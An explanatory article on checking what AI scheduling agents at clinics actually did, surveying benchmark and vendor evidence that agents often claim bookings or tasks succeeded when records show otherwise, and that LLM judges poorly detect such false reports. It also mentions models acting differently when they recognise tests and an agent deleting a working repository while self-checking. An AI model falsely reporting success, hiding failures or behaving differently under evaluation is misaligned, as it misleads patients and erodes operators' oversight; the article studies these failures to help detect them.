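# Checking what an AI scheduling agent actually did

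## What has to happen before an appointment has changed

AI scheduling agents answer a clinic's phone calls and messages and book, move or cancel appointments for patients. Each one is built around a language model, and it is an AI agent rather than just a chatbot because it can send commands to other software as well as talk. *How generative AI voice agents will transform medicine* (Adams, Acosta and Rajpurkar, 2025) describes the telephone kind as conversational systems that understand and produce natural speech in real time. The operator is the clinic or health system that deploys the agent and is responsible for its results.

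Suppose a patient phones to move a visit from Tuesday at 10:00 to Thursday at 2:30. The agent offers the Thursday slot, she accepts, and the agent tells her "you're all set." When she arrives on Thursday, the receptionist finds no appointment for that day. Perhaps the Tuesday visit is still on the schedule, marked as missed. A manager who read the transcript (the record of what the agent and the patient said, with or without the commands the agent sent) would conclude that the move went through, because the patient agreed to the new time and the agent confirmed it.

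Whether an appointment has changed depends on software separate from the agent. Most clinics keep their schedule in the electronic health record (EHR), the software that holds patients' records. In those clinics, the EHR's scheduling module is the system of record, meaning the clinic treats its entry as the true appointment. A patient's spoken request passes through several layers of software before that entry changes, and any layer can fail even if the earlier ones worked perfectly.

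### From the phone to the schedule

Speech recognition turns the patient's voice into text, and later layers often have no way to detect its mistakes. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026), which describes the phone agent that Hippocratic AI sells, gives the example of a Spanish "sí" transcribed as the letter C. Transcribing "Thursday" as "Tuesday" would do as much damage. The language model receives only the text, and if the clinic's transcript comes from the same recognizer, a misheard day looks the same there as a day the patient asked for. Hippocratic AI had people re-check the forms its agent filled in during a random 2.5% of production calls. Of the calls with at least one wrong field, the reviewers traced the errors in 60% to speech recognition or the software around the model, and in 40% to the form-filling model itself.

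The language model uses the text to infer what the patient wants and produces a tool call, a structured command to other software such as "book this slot," with fields for the patient, clinician, visit type and time. Integration software translates the tool call into a form the EHR accepts, logs in, sends it, and passes back any reply. A command that changes the system of record is called a write, while a read only retrieves information. The EHR applies its own rules to the write and either changes the schedule or rejects the command. Its reply, called an acknowledgement, may confirm either that it received the command or that it carried it out.

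Next, other systems use the updated schedule, above all to send reminders. Medecision, which makes care-management software, describes a typical arrangement in which the system sends an email and a text message upon booking, and further reminders as the date approaches. The patient, at the end of this chain, has heard a synthetic voice and may later get a text.

Amazon Connect Health, from Amazon's cloud-computing arm, Amazon Web Services (AWS), is a real example of this chain. AWS's *How We Built Healthcare AI You Can Trust* describes it as running from speech-to-text through agents built on language models to text-to-speech, with the EHR at the end. The appointment agent classifies each request as scheduling, rescheduling, cancelling or looking up a visit, then follows something like a decision tree. At each step it checks whether the conditions for the next step are met, calls a tool,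 and replies. If it fails to complete the task in three attempts, it transfers the caller to a person.

For hospitals that use Epic, a large American EHR, AWS's *Epic EHR integration* lists the commands the agent needs. The agent reads appointments through FHIR, the current standard format and web interface for exchanging health records. It finds open slots, books and cancels through Epic's private interfaces, using the commands GetOpenSlots, ScheduleAppointment and CancelAppointment. The list has no command for moving a visit. AWS wrote the guide before the product's November 2026 expansion, so the list may have grown. Moving the patient from Tuesday to Thursday therefore probably takes two writes, one to book and one to cancel. Either can succeed without the other, leaving her with two appointments if only the booking works or none if only the cancellation does.

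The agent does all of this under a service account, a non-human login that the hospital's Epic administrator creates and authorizes for every command on the list. The EHR's audit trail, a time-stamped log of which account did what to which record, probably lists that login, rather than the patient's name, as the author of the change.

The operator also decides whether the agent can complete a booking without staff. AWS's *Agent customization* describes an "AI autonomy" setting that either lets the patient complete the booking with the agent alone or has the agent collect preferences and leave the final action to staff. Under the second option, the schedule has not changed when the patient hangs up, so telling the patient "You're all set" would be false on every call, even if all the software worked as designed.

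### Six things "done" can mean

People say that an appointment change is "done" when they might mean any of six facts. Each calls for its own evidence.

| What "done" might mean | What would show it |
|---|---|
| The agent sent the command | An entry in the integration software's log with the tool call, its contents and its time |
| The EHR accepted the command | An acknowledgement that matches that particular command |
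| The EHR saved the change | A fresh query to the schedule that returns the new appointment and, for a move, no longer returns the old one |
| The saved change is the right one | A full read-back: a fresh query to the system of record after the write, compared field by field with what the patient asked for |
| Dependent systems have caught up | A direct look at each one, such as the reminder queue or the interpreter's bookings |
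| The patient knows | A message with the saved details that reached the patient, or better, her reply to it |

Software for human schedulers already allows for a booking being sent and then rejected. Salesforce's *User Workflow*, a guide for call-center staff who book into a hospital's EHR, lists handling any rejection by the source system as the step after booking the slot. Another caller may have already taken the slot, or the visit type may need a referral. A human scheduler sees the rejection on screen and tells the patient. When an AI agent does the booking, the rejection arrives as data, and the system has to make sure that what the agent says next reflects it.

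An EHR can also accept a change without having saved it, because an acknowledgement may mean only that the EHR has received the message. How much a reply proves varies by system, so operators have to find out what it proves in their own. The fresh query avoids this problem because it reads the schedule directly.

A saved appointment can still be the wrong one, and the software may give no warning. Prosper AI's *EHR Write-Back Accuracy for AI Voice Agents September 2026* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells such agents, describes cases in which the agent picks the wrong clinician's identifier, registers a visit under the caller's name when the caller was booking for a parent, or puts medical insurance in the field for workers' compensation. In each case the EHR accepts the data because they are valid, even though they are wrong.

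Corrections during a call can also cause this kind of error. Pennic (2026) reports in *AWS Expands Amazon Connect Health with Agentic AI for 24/7 Patient Access* that patients can interrupt Amazon's agent mid-sentence to change a date. This makes the conversation more natural, but operators should test what happens when the agent has already sent the command with the old date.

Even a read-back can miss an error if the software compares the schedule only with the tool call. Suppose a patient asks for Thursday, but speech recognition transcribes it as "Tuesday." The tool call requests Tuesday, the EHR books Tuesday, and the comparison finds no mismatch. The details also have to be checked with the patient, which in practice means repeating them to her and getting a clear yes before the write. According to Mukherjee and colleagues, Hippocratic AI's agent does this for names, dates and phone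 numbers on its forms, and only values the patient explicitly confirms go into the record.

Dependent systems include people and rooms. AWS's *Announcing agentic AI for healthcare patient engagement in Amazon Connect (Preview)* describes a patient who books a visit and then mentions needing an exam room with wheelchair access. The agent transfers the call to a staff member, who learns that the patient needs a mechanical lift. The appointment is on the schedule at the right time and with the right doctor, but the visit can't go ahead until someone arranges the lift. Similarly, a reminder system that still has the old Tuesday visit will text the patient about Tuesday, and she will have to decide whether to trust the text or her memory of the call.

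Hearing "you're all set" doesn't show that the patient knows what her appointment is, though it looks more like evidence of that than of the other five facts. If the appointment doesn't exist, she now believes something false. Even if it does, the phrase contains no date, clinician or place that she could check against what she thinks she agreed to.

The end state is what the records contain when the agent finishes. A false success occurs when the agent reports that a task is done but the end state shows it is not.

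### How the sentence can come without the action

A language model generates text in small pieces, choosing each as a likely continuation of the text before it. In ordinary scheduling conversations, a caller who agrees to a time usually hears next that the booking is complete. So after the patient says "yes, Thursday works," "you're all set" is a likely continuation whether or not anything has happened in the EHR.

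The tool call is also text that the model produces, in a fixed format that the surrounding software detects and carries out. The call and the sentence reporting the change are separate outputs, and the basic mechanism doesn't force either to wait for the other. The model may skip the tool call, or produce one with a malformed field, which the integration software rejects. The EHR may return an error, which the model receives as text but may not reflect in its next sentence. When the agent moves an appointment, the cancellation may succeed and the booking fail, and the model may still report that the whole move succeeded. Developers train models to match their reports to what their tools return, and the better models mostly do, but training doesn't guarantee it.

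*PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) tested ten models in 1,200 scenarios in which a second language model played the patient. The agent had 15 tools, including commands to list, schedule and cancel appointments in a simulated clinic. Like a real patient on the phone, the simulated patient received only the agent's replies, not the tool calls or their results. A panel of LLM judges, which are language models that decide from a transcript or log whether an agent succeeded, scored the agents. The judges did see the tool calls and results, so they could tell whether an appointment was "actually scheduled or merely claimed." The weakest models often failed by falsely claiming to have taken actions. The strongest failed on safety or workflow in only 1–3% of cases, and one of the causes was reliance on tool outputs that the agent had not verified.

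Tool calling alone does not stop an agent from confirming a booking that failed. Prosper AI says it does, because the agent produces its confirmation only after the EHR replies. But the same post lists production errors in which the EHR returned an error and the agent ignored it, even though those agents had tool calling. A rule in ordinary software, outside the model, would prevent this by holding back any confirmation until a success reply arrives. The rule is well worth having, but it would not catch a booking for the wrong Thursday, because the EHR returns a success reply for that too.

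### Use in late 2026, and the missing count

These agents are on general sale, but it is hard to say how many clinics let one change the schedule. At the end of 2025, almost none seemed to. HIT Consultant (2025) reported that when KLAS, a firm that researches health-care software, interviewed more than 3,000 respondents, only 17 mentioned agentic AI of any kind, and only one organization was using it. Those findings are now a year old, and this market changes quickly.

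Polls of medical practices show a lot of interest in AI but don't separately count agents that can write to a schedule. MGMA, the American association of medical-practice managers, found in September 2025 that 68% of 351 respondents had added or expanded AI tools that year. The second most common use, after clinical documentation, was scheduling and patient communications, which included reminders and phone trees. In February 2026 MGMA asked where practices were turning to AI and automation to improve access. Of 177 respondents, 31% answered scheduling and 27% calls, but "scheduling" included ordinary online self-booking.

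Amazon's appointment agent was still in preview when Amazon Connect Health launched in March 2026, according to AWS's *Introducing Amazon Connect Health, Agentic AI Built for Healthcare* (2026). It became generally available on November 17 and now offers scheduling, rescheduling and cancelling, including for complex specialty visits, according to AWS's *Amazon Connect Health*. The live results that AWS cites are mostly about checking callers' identities. Kayser (2026), in *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do*, reports that these checks save UC San Diego Health about a minute per call, or 630 staff hours a week, which would imply about 38,000 calls. Temple Health in Philadelphia has used the product for identity checks on thousands of calls a week since June. Temple's announced next steps are prescriptions, password resets and general information, and do not include appointments.

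AWS reports that its agent met the patient's goal in 78.2% of scheduling cases in a test where language models played the patients. It does not report how many of the other 21.8% ended with a wrong or missing appointment and how many the agent handed to staff, which is a less serious problem.

Nobody seems to have published an independent count of false or failed bookings by AI agents in live clinics. There is little outside evidence of any kind. When KLAS reviewed the scheduling-agent company Assort Health in August 2026, it spoke to 8 people at 6 organizations and labeled the findings as early data.

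The available evidence comes from vendors. Mukherjee and colleagues audited thousands of scheduling interactions and found that in 0.49% of them, Hippocratic AI's agent told patients about a booking that did not exist. The rate fell to 0.13% with a live checker that confirms appointments against the scheduling system during the call. The researchers report that later automated checks caught the remaining cases within minutes, in time for staff to call the patient back. These figures are useful, and few companies publish them, but they come from a company's audit of its own product and cover only missing appointments, not wrong ones. Mukherjee and colleagues also give a booking error rate of 13.7% for the company's main model working alone and 0.1% for the complete system. If those two rates measure the same thing, the checks around the model prevent nearly all of its booking errors.

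Prosper AI reports a much larger problem, with "hallucinated" EHR writes falling from 10% to 1% after it added checks that run before the write. It doesn't give the number of calls or define "hallucinated" precisely enough for a comparison with Hippocratic AI's figures. The roughly eightfold gap between the two vendors' best figures could reflect a real difference in quality or just a difference in what each company counts.

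An outsider could confirm what the agent did only through reconciliation, which means matching every action the agent reported against every change in the system of record, in both directions. This would find appointments that the agent reported but the schedule lacks, as well as schedule changes that no conversation explains, such as a cancellation nobody requested. Reconciliation requires both the agent's logs and the clinic's schedule, and usually only the operator has access to both.

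## How often agents' reports of success were false in two sets of test runs

Researchers who test AI agents on a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing models, control the database as well as the agent. They can therefore compare each report of success with the records, which an outsider can't do at a clinic. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, made this comparison for two benchmarks, tau2-bench and AppWorld. Tau2-bench includes an airline, and changing a flight for a waiting customer is a lot like moving a medical appointment, though neither benchmark includes a clinic. In one of Advani's examples, the airline's agent confirms a changed reservation and a $686 refund, but the database has no record of either.

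### How the benchmarks establish what happened

In each tau2-bench task, a language model plays a customer of an airline, a shop or a telecom company. The agent talks to the customer and uses tools that read and change the company's simulated database. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database's final state with the state the task required. A match scores 1 and anything else scores 0, whatever the agent said. Advani took 9,876 complete runs from the benchmark's public leaderboard, by eight models including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The agents succeeded in 8,146 runs and failed in 1,730, or 17.5%.

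Because the score is all or nothing, an agent that changes the flight correctly but refunds the wrong amount gets the same 0 as an agent that does nothing. "Failed" therefore covers missing, wrong and half-finished changes.

AppWorld consists of everyday chores in simulated apps for email, calendars, payments, music and shopping. The agent operates the apps through their software interfaces, and programs then check what changed in the databases. When it finishes, the agent records a status of "success" or "fail" instead of writing a closing message to a customer, so its report needs no interpretation.

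Advani used published AppWorld runs by four older models (GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder) in four agent designs. An agent design is the software around the model that controls how it plans and acts. Two of the designs never recorded any status except "success", which they recorded 2,602 times. Advani excluded those designs because a status that never varies can't distinguish successful runs from failed ones, and also excluded runs that stopped without a status. That left 1,879 failed runs. The agent had recorded "success" in 1,425 of them and "fail" in 454.

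### Sorting the closing messages

Tau2-bench has no such status, so Advani had to work out from the agent's last message whether it had claimed success. A program searched the last messages of the 1,730 failed runs for phrases from two lists. The first list has claims of completion, such as "successfully," "has been" and "you're all set," and the second has admissions and handoffs, such as "I cannot," "transferring you to a human" and "shall I proceed." The program labeled a run a false success if the message had phrases only from the first list, an honest failure if it had phrases only from the second, and ambiguous if it had phrases from both or neither. It labeled 616 runs false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 ambiguous.

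Phrase lists are crude: "No refund has been issued" contains "has been," so the program would count it as a claim of success unless the message also had a phrase from the other list. To see how much this mattered, Advani checked 200 failed runs by hand, half of which the program had labeled false success and half honest failure. Advani labeled each run before seeing the program's label, and the two matched in 91.5% of cases, which is good agreement for so simple a method. In 11 of the 17 disagreements, Advani found the message ambiguous. But the sample left out the 361 runs that the program had called ambiguous, so we don't know how many of those were really claims of success.

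The label also doesn't mean that every claim in the message was untrue. Suppose an agent correctly reports one refund but forgets a second item the customer wanted to return. The program records a false success because the run scores 0 and the message contains a completion phrase. Some of the 616 are probably of this kind. They are still worth counting for an operator, because a patient can be correctly told about her new appointment when the old one was never canceled.

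### The chance that a reported success is false

Advani reports how often the agent claimed success when it had failed: 45% of failures in airline, 47% in retail and 3% in telecom. But an operator usually starts with the agent's report of success and wants to know the chance that the task failed anyway.

That chance depends on three quantities. Let F be the share of all tasks that fail, s the share of failures that the agent reports as successes, and c the share of real successes that it reports as successes. Then:

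chance that a reported success is false = F × s / (F × s + (1 − F) × c)

In tau2-bench, 17.5% of runs failed (F = 0.175), and the agent reported success in 35.6% of those failures (s = 0.356). Nobody classified the closing messages of the 8,146 successful runs, so the share that reported success (c) is unknown. If all of them did, c is 1 and 7.0% of the agent's reports of success were false, or 616 out of 8,762 (616 plus 8,146). The table repeats the calculation for each domain. Its airline and retail counts are derived from Advani's percentages.

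| Domain | Runs | Failures | False successes | Share of failures | Share of reported successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | about 177 | 45% | 11.2% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | about 424 | 47% | 11.9% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 15 | 3% | 0.4% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 616 | 36% | 7.0% |

So in the two domains most like appointment scheduling, roughly one reported success in nine was false.

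Both assumptions behind these figures make them lower. The calculation assumes that every successful run ended with a claim of success. If only 80% did, the overall figure would rise from 7.0% to 8.6%. It also counts none of the 361 ambiguous failures as reports of success. Counting all of them would give 977 false reports out of 9,123, or 10.7% overall and about 17% in retail. An operator can avoid these assumptions by checking a random sample of the agent's reported successes against the schedule. If 300 checks find no false report, the true rate is probably below 1%.

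An agent's failure rate matters at least as much as how often it misreports failures. The strongest models failed at about 2% of tasks in Amazon's simulated clinic. If an agent failed that rarely but still misreported 47% of its failures, as in retail, about 1% of its reported successes would be false, compared with about 12% in retail. At a clinic with 1,000 appointment changes a week, nine or ten patients a week would still receive a false confirmation.

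The AppWorld runs were at the other extreme. Agents in the two designs that Advani kept recorded "success" 2,014 times, but 1,425 (71%) of those runs had failed. The agents misreported 75.8% of the failures for which they recorded a status, which is a bad rate, but the 71% is so high mainly because these older models failed at most of the tasks.

### Differences between models

On tau2-bench, agents reported between 13% (GPT-5.2) and 79% (Qwen3-Max-Thinking) of their failures as successes. The share was 30–35% for the two Claude models and about 40–50% for the Gemini models and GLM-5. On AppWorld, it ranged from 67% to 89%.

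Qwen3-Max-Thinking writes out its reasoning before it answers. Advani found that when the model falsely reported success, it used this reasoning to argue that the action should have worked, without checking whether it had. This shows that long reasoning doesn't replace querying the database, though one model on one benchmark can't settle whether reasoning helps in general.

These shares don't show which models mislead customers most often, because Advani doesn't give each model's failure rate. If a model fails 5% of the time and misreports 79% of its failures as successes, about 4% of its success reports will be false. If a model fails 30% of the time and misreports only 13% of its failures, about 5% will be false. A customer therefore needs both rates from a vendor to work out how often a success report is false.

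In the AppWorld logs, the agent in a typical false success read a lot of data, such as lists of transactions or saved payment cards, and then recorded "success." In runs where the agent failed and said so, it had more often tried the same write several times. A scheduling agent could report a false success by searching for open slots, discussing them with the patient and confirming a booking without ever sending the booking command.

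### Why telecom was different

Telecom had only 15 false successes among 442 failures, and in 79% of the failures the agent admitted the problem or handed the customer over. Advani points to telecom's "dual-control" setup, in which the simulated customer can also act and can check the state independently. In airline and retail, only the agent can change the records. Telecom tasks include fixing a faulty device, and if the agent announces a repair while the customer's phone still has no signal, the customer is likely to say so.

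This explanation is plausible, and Advani presents it as a hypothesis. Telecom differs from the other domains in several ways at once. Its tasks involve troubleshooting, and its failure rate was about half that of airline and retail (11% against 22%). The phrase lists may also have contributed to the gap, since they include refunds, reservations and orders but nothing specific to a working connection. They can't explain all of it, though, because even if every ambiguous telecom failure were a false success, telecom's share would be 21%, less than half of airline's.

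Telecom is the only dual-control domain, so the effect of the customer seeing the state can't be separated from the effects of telecom's other differences. A better test would run the same tasks twice, once with a customer who can see the records and once with one who can't.

Someone phoning a clinic is normally in the same position as the airline customer, because only the agent can see the schedule. If Advani's hypothesis is right, having the clinic's online portal open during the call would give the patient some protection against a false confirmation. The agent could also query the records itself, but the telecom result doesn't test that remedy.

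### LLM judges that read the log

Companies that run thousands of agent conversations can't have people read them all, so many use an LLM judge. Advani tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3-70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini as judges. Each judge read tau2-bench runs and gave a verdict on whether the agent had completed the task, along with a confidence level for that verdict. Advani turned these answers into a suspicion score for each run and measured how well the scores separated false successes from real ones.

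The measure was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen false success has a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real success, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

The judges scored between 0.46 and 0.64. Advani tried showing them the whole conversation, removing the agent's closing message, removing everything the agent said, giving them a checklist, and having them go through the run turn by turn. The best result, 0.64, came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when the closing message was removed. Three of the judges also received the task's full specification, including the list of actions the agent should have taken. With it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.63 and the other two scored about 0.53.

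Advani argues that the judges took confident language as evidence of completion. On a completion scale from 0 to 1, three judges rated runs with completion phrases 0.27 to 0.36 points higher than runs in which the agent admitted failure. A clinic manager who trusts the agent's claims in a transcript could make the same mistake.

Confident language can't fully explain the judges' errors. When Advani removed all of the agent's sentences and left only the customer's requests and the tool results, no judge scored above 0.61. Tool logs can also mislead, since a wrong command can return a success message. To notice the error, a judge has to work out what the records should have contained and compare that with what the agent did. The judges given the list of expected actions had the information they needed to do this and still didn't manage it. Ordinary software makes such comparisons reliably,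 and tau2-bench's own scoring program makes one for every run.

Advani also reports that judges failed on AppWorld, with a best AUROC of 0.54, but this result doesn't show that judges mistake failed runs for successful ones. All 200 runs in the AppWorld test had failed, half of them false successes and half honest failures, so "no, the task was not completed" was the correct answer every time. A judge that gave that answer with the same confidence each time would score 0.5. The tau2-bench comparison included real successes, so its result does show that judges make this mistake.

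All five judges are now older models, and newer ones may do better. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about any failure rate that relies on LLM judges, including the 1–3% from Amazon's simulated clinic.

### A classifier that counts words

Advani also trained much simpler programs to do the same job. One kind counts the words and two-word phrases in a run, gives more weight to the rarer ones (a method called TF-IDF), and learns from labeled examples which of them are associated with false success. On tasks absent from the training examples, two versions of this classifier reached AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.85, and a neural network with 184 million parameters did no better.

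In the test closest to real use, the classifier flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs for a person to review. It caught 72% of the false successes, and half of its flags were false alarms. Out of 1,000 reported successes, of which about 70 would be false, a reviewer would open 100 and find about 50 false successes. About 20 more would remain among the other 900. Flagging 20% of runs caught 89% of the false successes, but more than two-thirds of the flags were false alarms.

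The classifier would probably catch fewer than 72% on new tasks. The 72% figure is consistent with the AUROC of 0.94 that Advani measured when runs of the same task could appear in both the training and the test data, but not with the 0.83 for unfamiliar tasks.

Advani's comparison of the classifier with the best judge, which caught only 13% of false successes at the same flag rate, is unfair. The published precision and recall imply that nearly half of the runs in the judge's test were false successes, against about 7% in the classifier's. When nearly half the runs are false successes, even a perfect judge that flags a tenth of all runs can catch only a little over a fifth of them. AUROC is a better comparison because it doesn't depend on how common false successes are. The classifier scored 0.83 and the judge 0.64, so the classifier is clearly better, but by much less than the four to eight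 times that Advani's catch rates suggest. It is also far faster, taking about a millisecond per run against the judge's four seconds.

A clinic would have to train its own version of the classifier. When Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse, AUROC fell to about 0.69. With 50 labeled examples of each kind from the new domain, AUROC rose to 0.79, and with 100 to 0.83. To get those 100, somebody at the clinic would have to find 100 false confirmations by comparing reports with the schedule. An operator that could automate this comparison could check every appointment the same way, and would have little need for a classifier that guesses from the wording. The classifier makes more sense where looking up the record is slow or expensive, which it normally isn't for a single appointment.

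### What the newer models do

Newer versions have replaced most of the models in Advani's tau2-bench runs. Anthropic, for example, has moved from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Fable 5.2, which it announced on November 9 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The recent measurements come mostly from coding and document work. They help show whether the problem has gone away, but can't be used to estimate how often agents falsely report success in scheduling appointments.

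Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review sets of files and report what they had covered. A program checked each agent's log to see whether at least one distinctive line from every file had reached the model. An LLM judge then compared the agent's report with the program's list of unread files. This was much easier than the task Advani's judges had, because the judge didn't have to work out what had happened.

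The agents left at least one file unopened in 774 of 1,140 runs, or 68%. In 409 of those runs they explicitly claimed a complete review, in 213 they didn't mention the omission, and in 152 they admitted it. If the agents also claimed a complete review in every run where they opened all the files, 53% of all such claims were false.

That is far above the 11–12% for airline and retail, mainly because the agents fell short about three times as often. The share of shortfalls that they misreported outright was 53%, not much higher than the 45% and 47% in Advani's runs. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to make thoroughness difficult, and they warn against applying the rates to other work. Booking an appointment takes only a few commands, so a scheduling agent should fall short much less often. When it does fall short, though, these results give little reason to expect it to admit this. Within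 the Claude and GPT families, more capable models were no more candid about incomplete reviews than less capable ones.

Smyth and colleagues suspect that training is part of the cause of the false reports, though they didn't test this. If the people or programs grading a model check only its final report, a convincing claim of completion can earn as much reward as doing the work.

Counting only explicit false claims can make a model look better than it is. Grok-4.6 falsely claimed a complete review in 10% of its incomplete runs, the lowest rate of the twelve models, but in another 66% it didn't mention that the review was incomplete. A scheduling agent makes the same kind of omission when it confirms a new visit without mentioning that a cancellation failed.

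False reports often describe real work but exaggerate what it achieved. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classifies 235 of the unfaithful claims it examines (69.3%) as overstating success. In 56 cases, the agent took an intermediate result, such as a limited test, as proof that the whole thing worked. A scheduling agent that treats "message received" as "appointment booked" would make the same error.

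OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of how often models made false statements in coding reports, including claims of actions that never happened. At the highest reasoning setting, the older GPT-5.6 Sol made such statements four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. When a task needed a search tool that was unavailable, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to say so ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI picked the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty, so the ratios are more informative than the rates.

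OpenAI also replayed 54,218 of its own staff's coding tasks with both models. A monitor flagged low-severity misbehavior in 13.6% of the tasks with GPT-6 Astra and 19.5% with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI lists overclaiming success as one example of such misbehavior, but the category includes much else, so each model's rate of false completion claims should be lower.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports that the model is less likely than its predecessors to falsely claim it completed a task, but more likely to comply when its instructions ask it to say something false that it judges fairly harmless. This should concern anyone who writes instructions for a scheduling agent. A line such as "always end by confirming the booking" was presumably written for calls in which the booking worked, but the agent may also follow it when the booking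 failed.

Results for the earlier Claude Fable 5 show how much these rates depend on the test. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, quotes Anthropic's June system card as giving a 4.6% rate of dishonest summaries of coding work for Fable 5, against 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. Three months later, Smyth and colleagues found that Fable 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 39 of 100 runs. Both results can be right because the tasks were different, but an operator can't rely on either figure to estimate how often an agent will misreport appointment changes.

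Models can also behave differently when they recognize a test. Anthropic's investigators found signs in 43% of audit transcripts that Mythos 5.2 was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites this figure from the model's system card and objects that the card has little information about how the behavior changed, or in which direction. Without that information, nobody can say whether the model makes false claims more or less often with real users than it did in the audit.

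## Experiments on agents checking their own work

A web agent built on Meta's Llama-3.3-70B had to log in to a practice website. It typed a username and password and clicked "Login." The page then showed a "Logout" link, and the agent correctly noted that this meant the login had worked. It then clicked that link, which logged it out. The "Login" link came back, and the agent finally reported, "Login link is present, indicating a successful login." It made this mistake in 34 of 89 runs. A separate program caught the mistake each time by comparing the final page with a success condition that the tester had set in advance and hidden from the agent.

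An agent can check its work and still report falsely, as this agent did when it looked at the page after its last action and cited what it saw there. Whether checking helps depends on why the report was false, and there are three main causes. The agent may not check at all, for example if it announces a booking without querying the schedule. It may misread or overlook the evidence, as the web agent did. Or it may conceal a failure, which here means that its log shows it registered the failure but its report omits it, whatever the reason.

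Whether an agent reports a failure also depends on how obvious the failure is. The same tester gave two other models four web tasks, for 160 runs in all. In 91 runs the agent failed but reported success, and it never admitted a failure. But when the tester cut off the login session halfway through, which brought back the login page, Mistral Small reported the problem in 18 of 20 runs. An agent that reports a crashed scheduling system may still fail to notice that it booked an appointment for the wrong Thursday.

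### What agents' own checks catch

Coding agents rarely skip checking their own work. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten agents that work by typing commands into a computer. For each run, they found when the agent first had a complete solution, rebuilt that state in a fresh copy of the environment, and ran the benchmark's official grader on it. This let them compare the agent's own verdict with the correct one.

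The agents checked 99.5% of their solutions, but the checks caught only 61% of the wrong ones. When a check reported an error, the solution was wrong 93% of the time, but when it reported none, the solution was correct only 52% of the time. The agents fixed about half of the errors they detected.

The 52% is low partly because the tasks were hard. The published rates imply that roughly two-thirds of the first solutions were wrong. If a scheduling agent got 95% of its bookings right the first time and checked them equally well, about 98% of the bookings that passed would be correct. But its checks would still miss nearly 40% of the wrong bookings.

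An agent can miss an error in its own work if its check relies on the same misunderstanding that caused the error. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that wrote a pattern for finding dates in log files. The pattern failed when the date came before the network address. The agent tested the pattern and declared the task complete, and only a separate reviewing model tried a line with the date first. Likewise, a scheduling agent that misheard the day will check for an appointment on the wrong day and find the one it booked.

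Zhang and colleagues compared 17 ways of checking an agent's work, using seven coding models. On a set of command-line tasks, telling the agent at the start to verify its work raised the share of tasks solved by 1 to 3 percentage points. Making it recheck when it tried to finish raised the share by 1 to 6 points, and some versions cost over 1.7 times as much to run. A separate reviewing model, which could run tests but not change the work, raised the share by 6 to 9.5 points at no more than 1.25 times the cost.

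Self-checks also did damage. Zhang and colleagues told agents to verify their work, and one deleted a working code repository to prepare for another test, failing a task that it passed without the instruction. In *Vestrum* (2026), a study of the software around agents, an automatic auditor rewrote 82 of 120 finished answers, repairing 5 and breaking 9. A scheduling agent that "tests" a booking by sending it again may create a duplicate. A clinic can avoid this kind of damage by giving the checking step read-only access to the schedule.

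### Robots that had already seen the failure

AI agents checked their work much less often when they controlled robots. In *RUIBench*, Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave two agents 30 tasks with robot arms, such as finding a fake coin with a balance or inserting a graphics card. Each agent had to declare when it was finished. A program then scored the physical result without showing the agent the score.

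Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5.5, ended 82.1% of its failed attempts by claiming it had completed the task. Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, did so in 70.9% of its failed attempts. Each agent failed about 30% of its attempts, so 26% of Claude Code's completion claims and 22% of Codex's were false.

In a closer analysis of 23 tasks, Claude Code made 69.7% of its false claims without taking another look at the scene, compared with 92.1% for Codex. The agents already had pictures of the result, though, because the software sent them new camera images after every arm movement. Bai and colleagues showed the last of these images to a model with no memory of the attempt, and it recognized the failure in 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's.

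For Codex, the judge was the same model that had made the false claims. So in most cases the model recognized the failure when asked only to judge the pictures, after missing it at the end of a long task. These percentages cover only false claims, so they don't measure how often the judge would reject a task that had gone well. The judge had better material than the LLM judges Advani tested on conversation logs, because a picture of the finished work shows the end state directly.

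Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, found a similar pattern in 95 failed runs by teams of agents working on research questions and software. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence of the error before the run failed. In 88% of those, no agent acted on it. The percentages are approximate because a language model labeled the runs, but they suggest that collecting more evidence won't help much if the same agent has to interpret it.

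Bai and colleagues also tested a software check that told the agent whether each grasp or placement had worked. Without the check, the agent claimed completion in 14 of 16 failed attempts (87.5%). With it, the agent did so in 13 of 16 (81.2%), and when the software also retried failed actions, in 15 of 20 (75.0%). The number of false claims barely changed, and each condition had only 60 attempts.

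The checks agreed with human labels 88.6% of the time, so inaccuracy probably wasn't the main problem. Each check tested a single action, and a task can fail even if every action in it succeeds. For example, an agent moving an appointment may successfully cancel one visit and book another, but cancel the wrong visit.

### Giving the agent the true end state

A check of the whole task compares the records with what the user asked for. Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, measured how much such a check helps. Each test ran twice with the same task, model and deliberately introduced fault, changing only the interface between the agent and its tools. In the tests of final reports, the tool sometimes reported success when the change had not happened, or failure when it had. Only one of the two interfaces gave the agent evidence from the records about whether the requested state existed.

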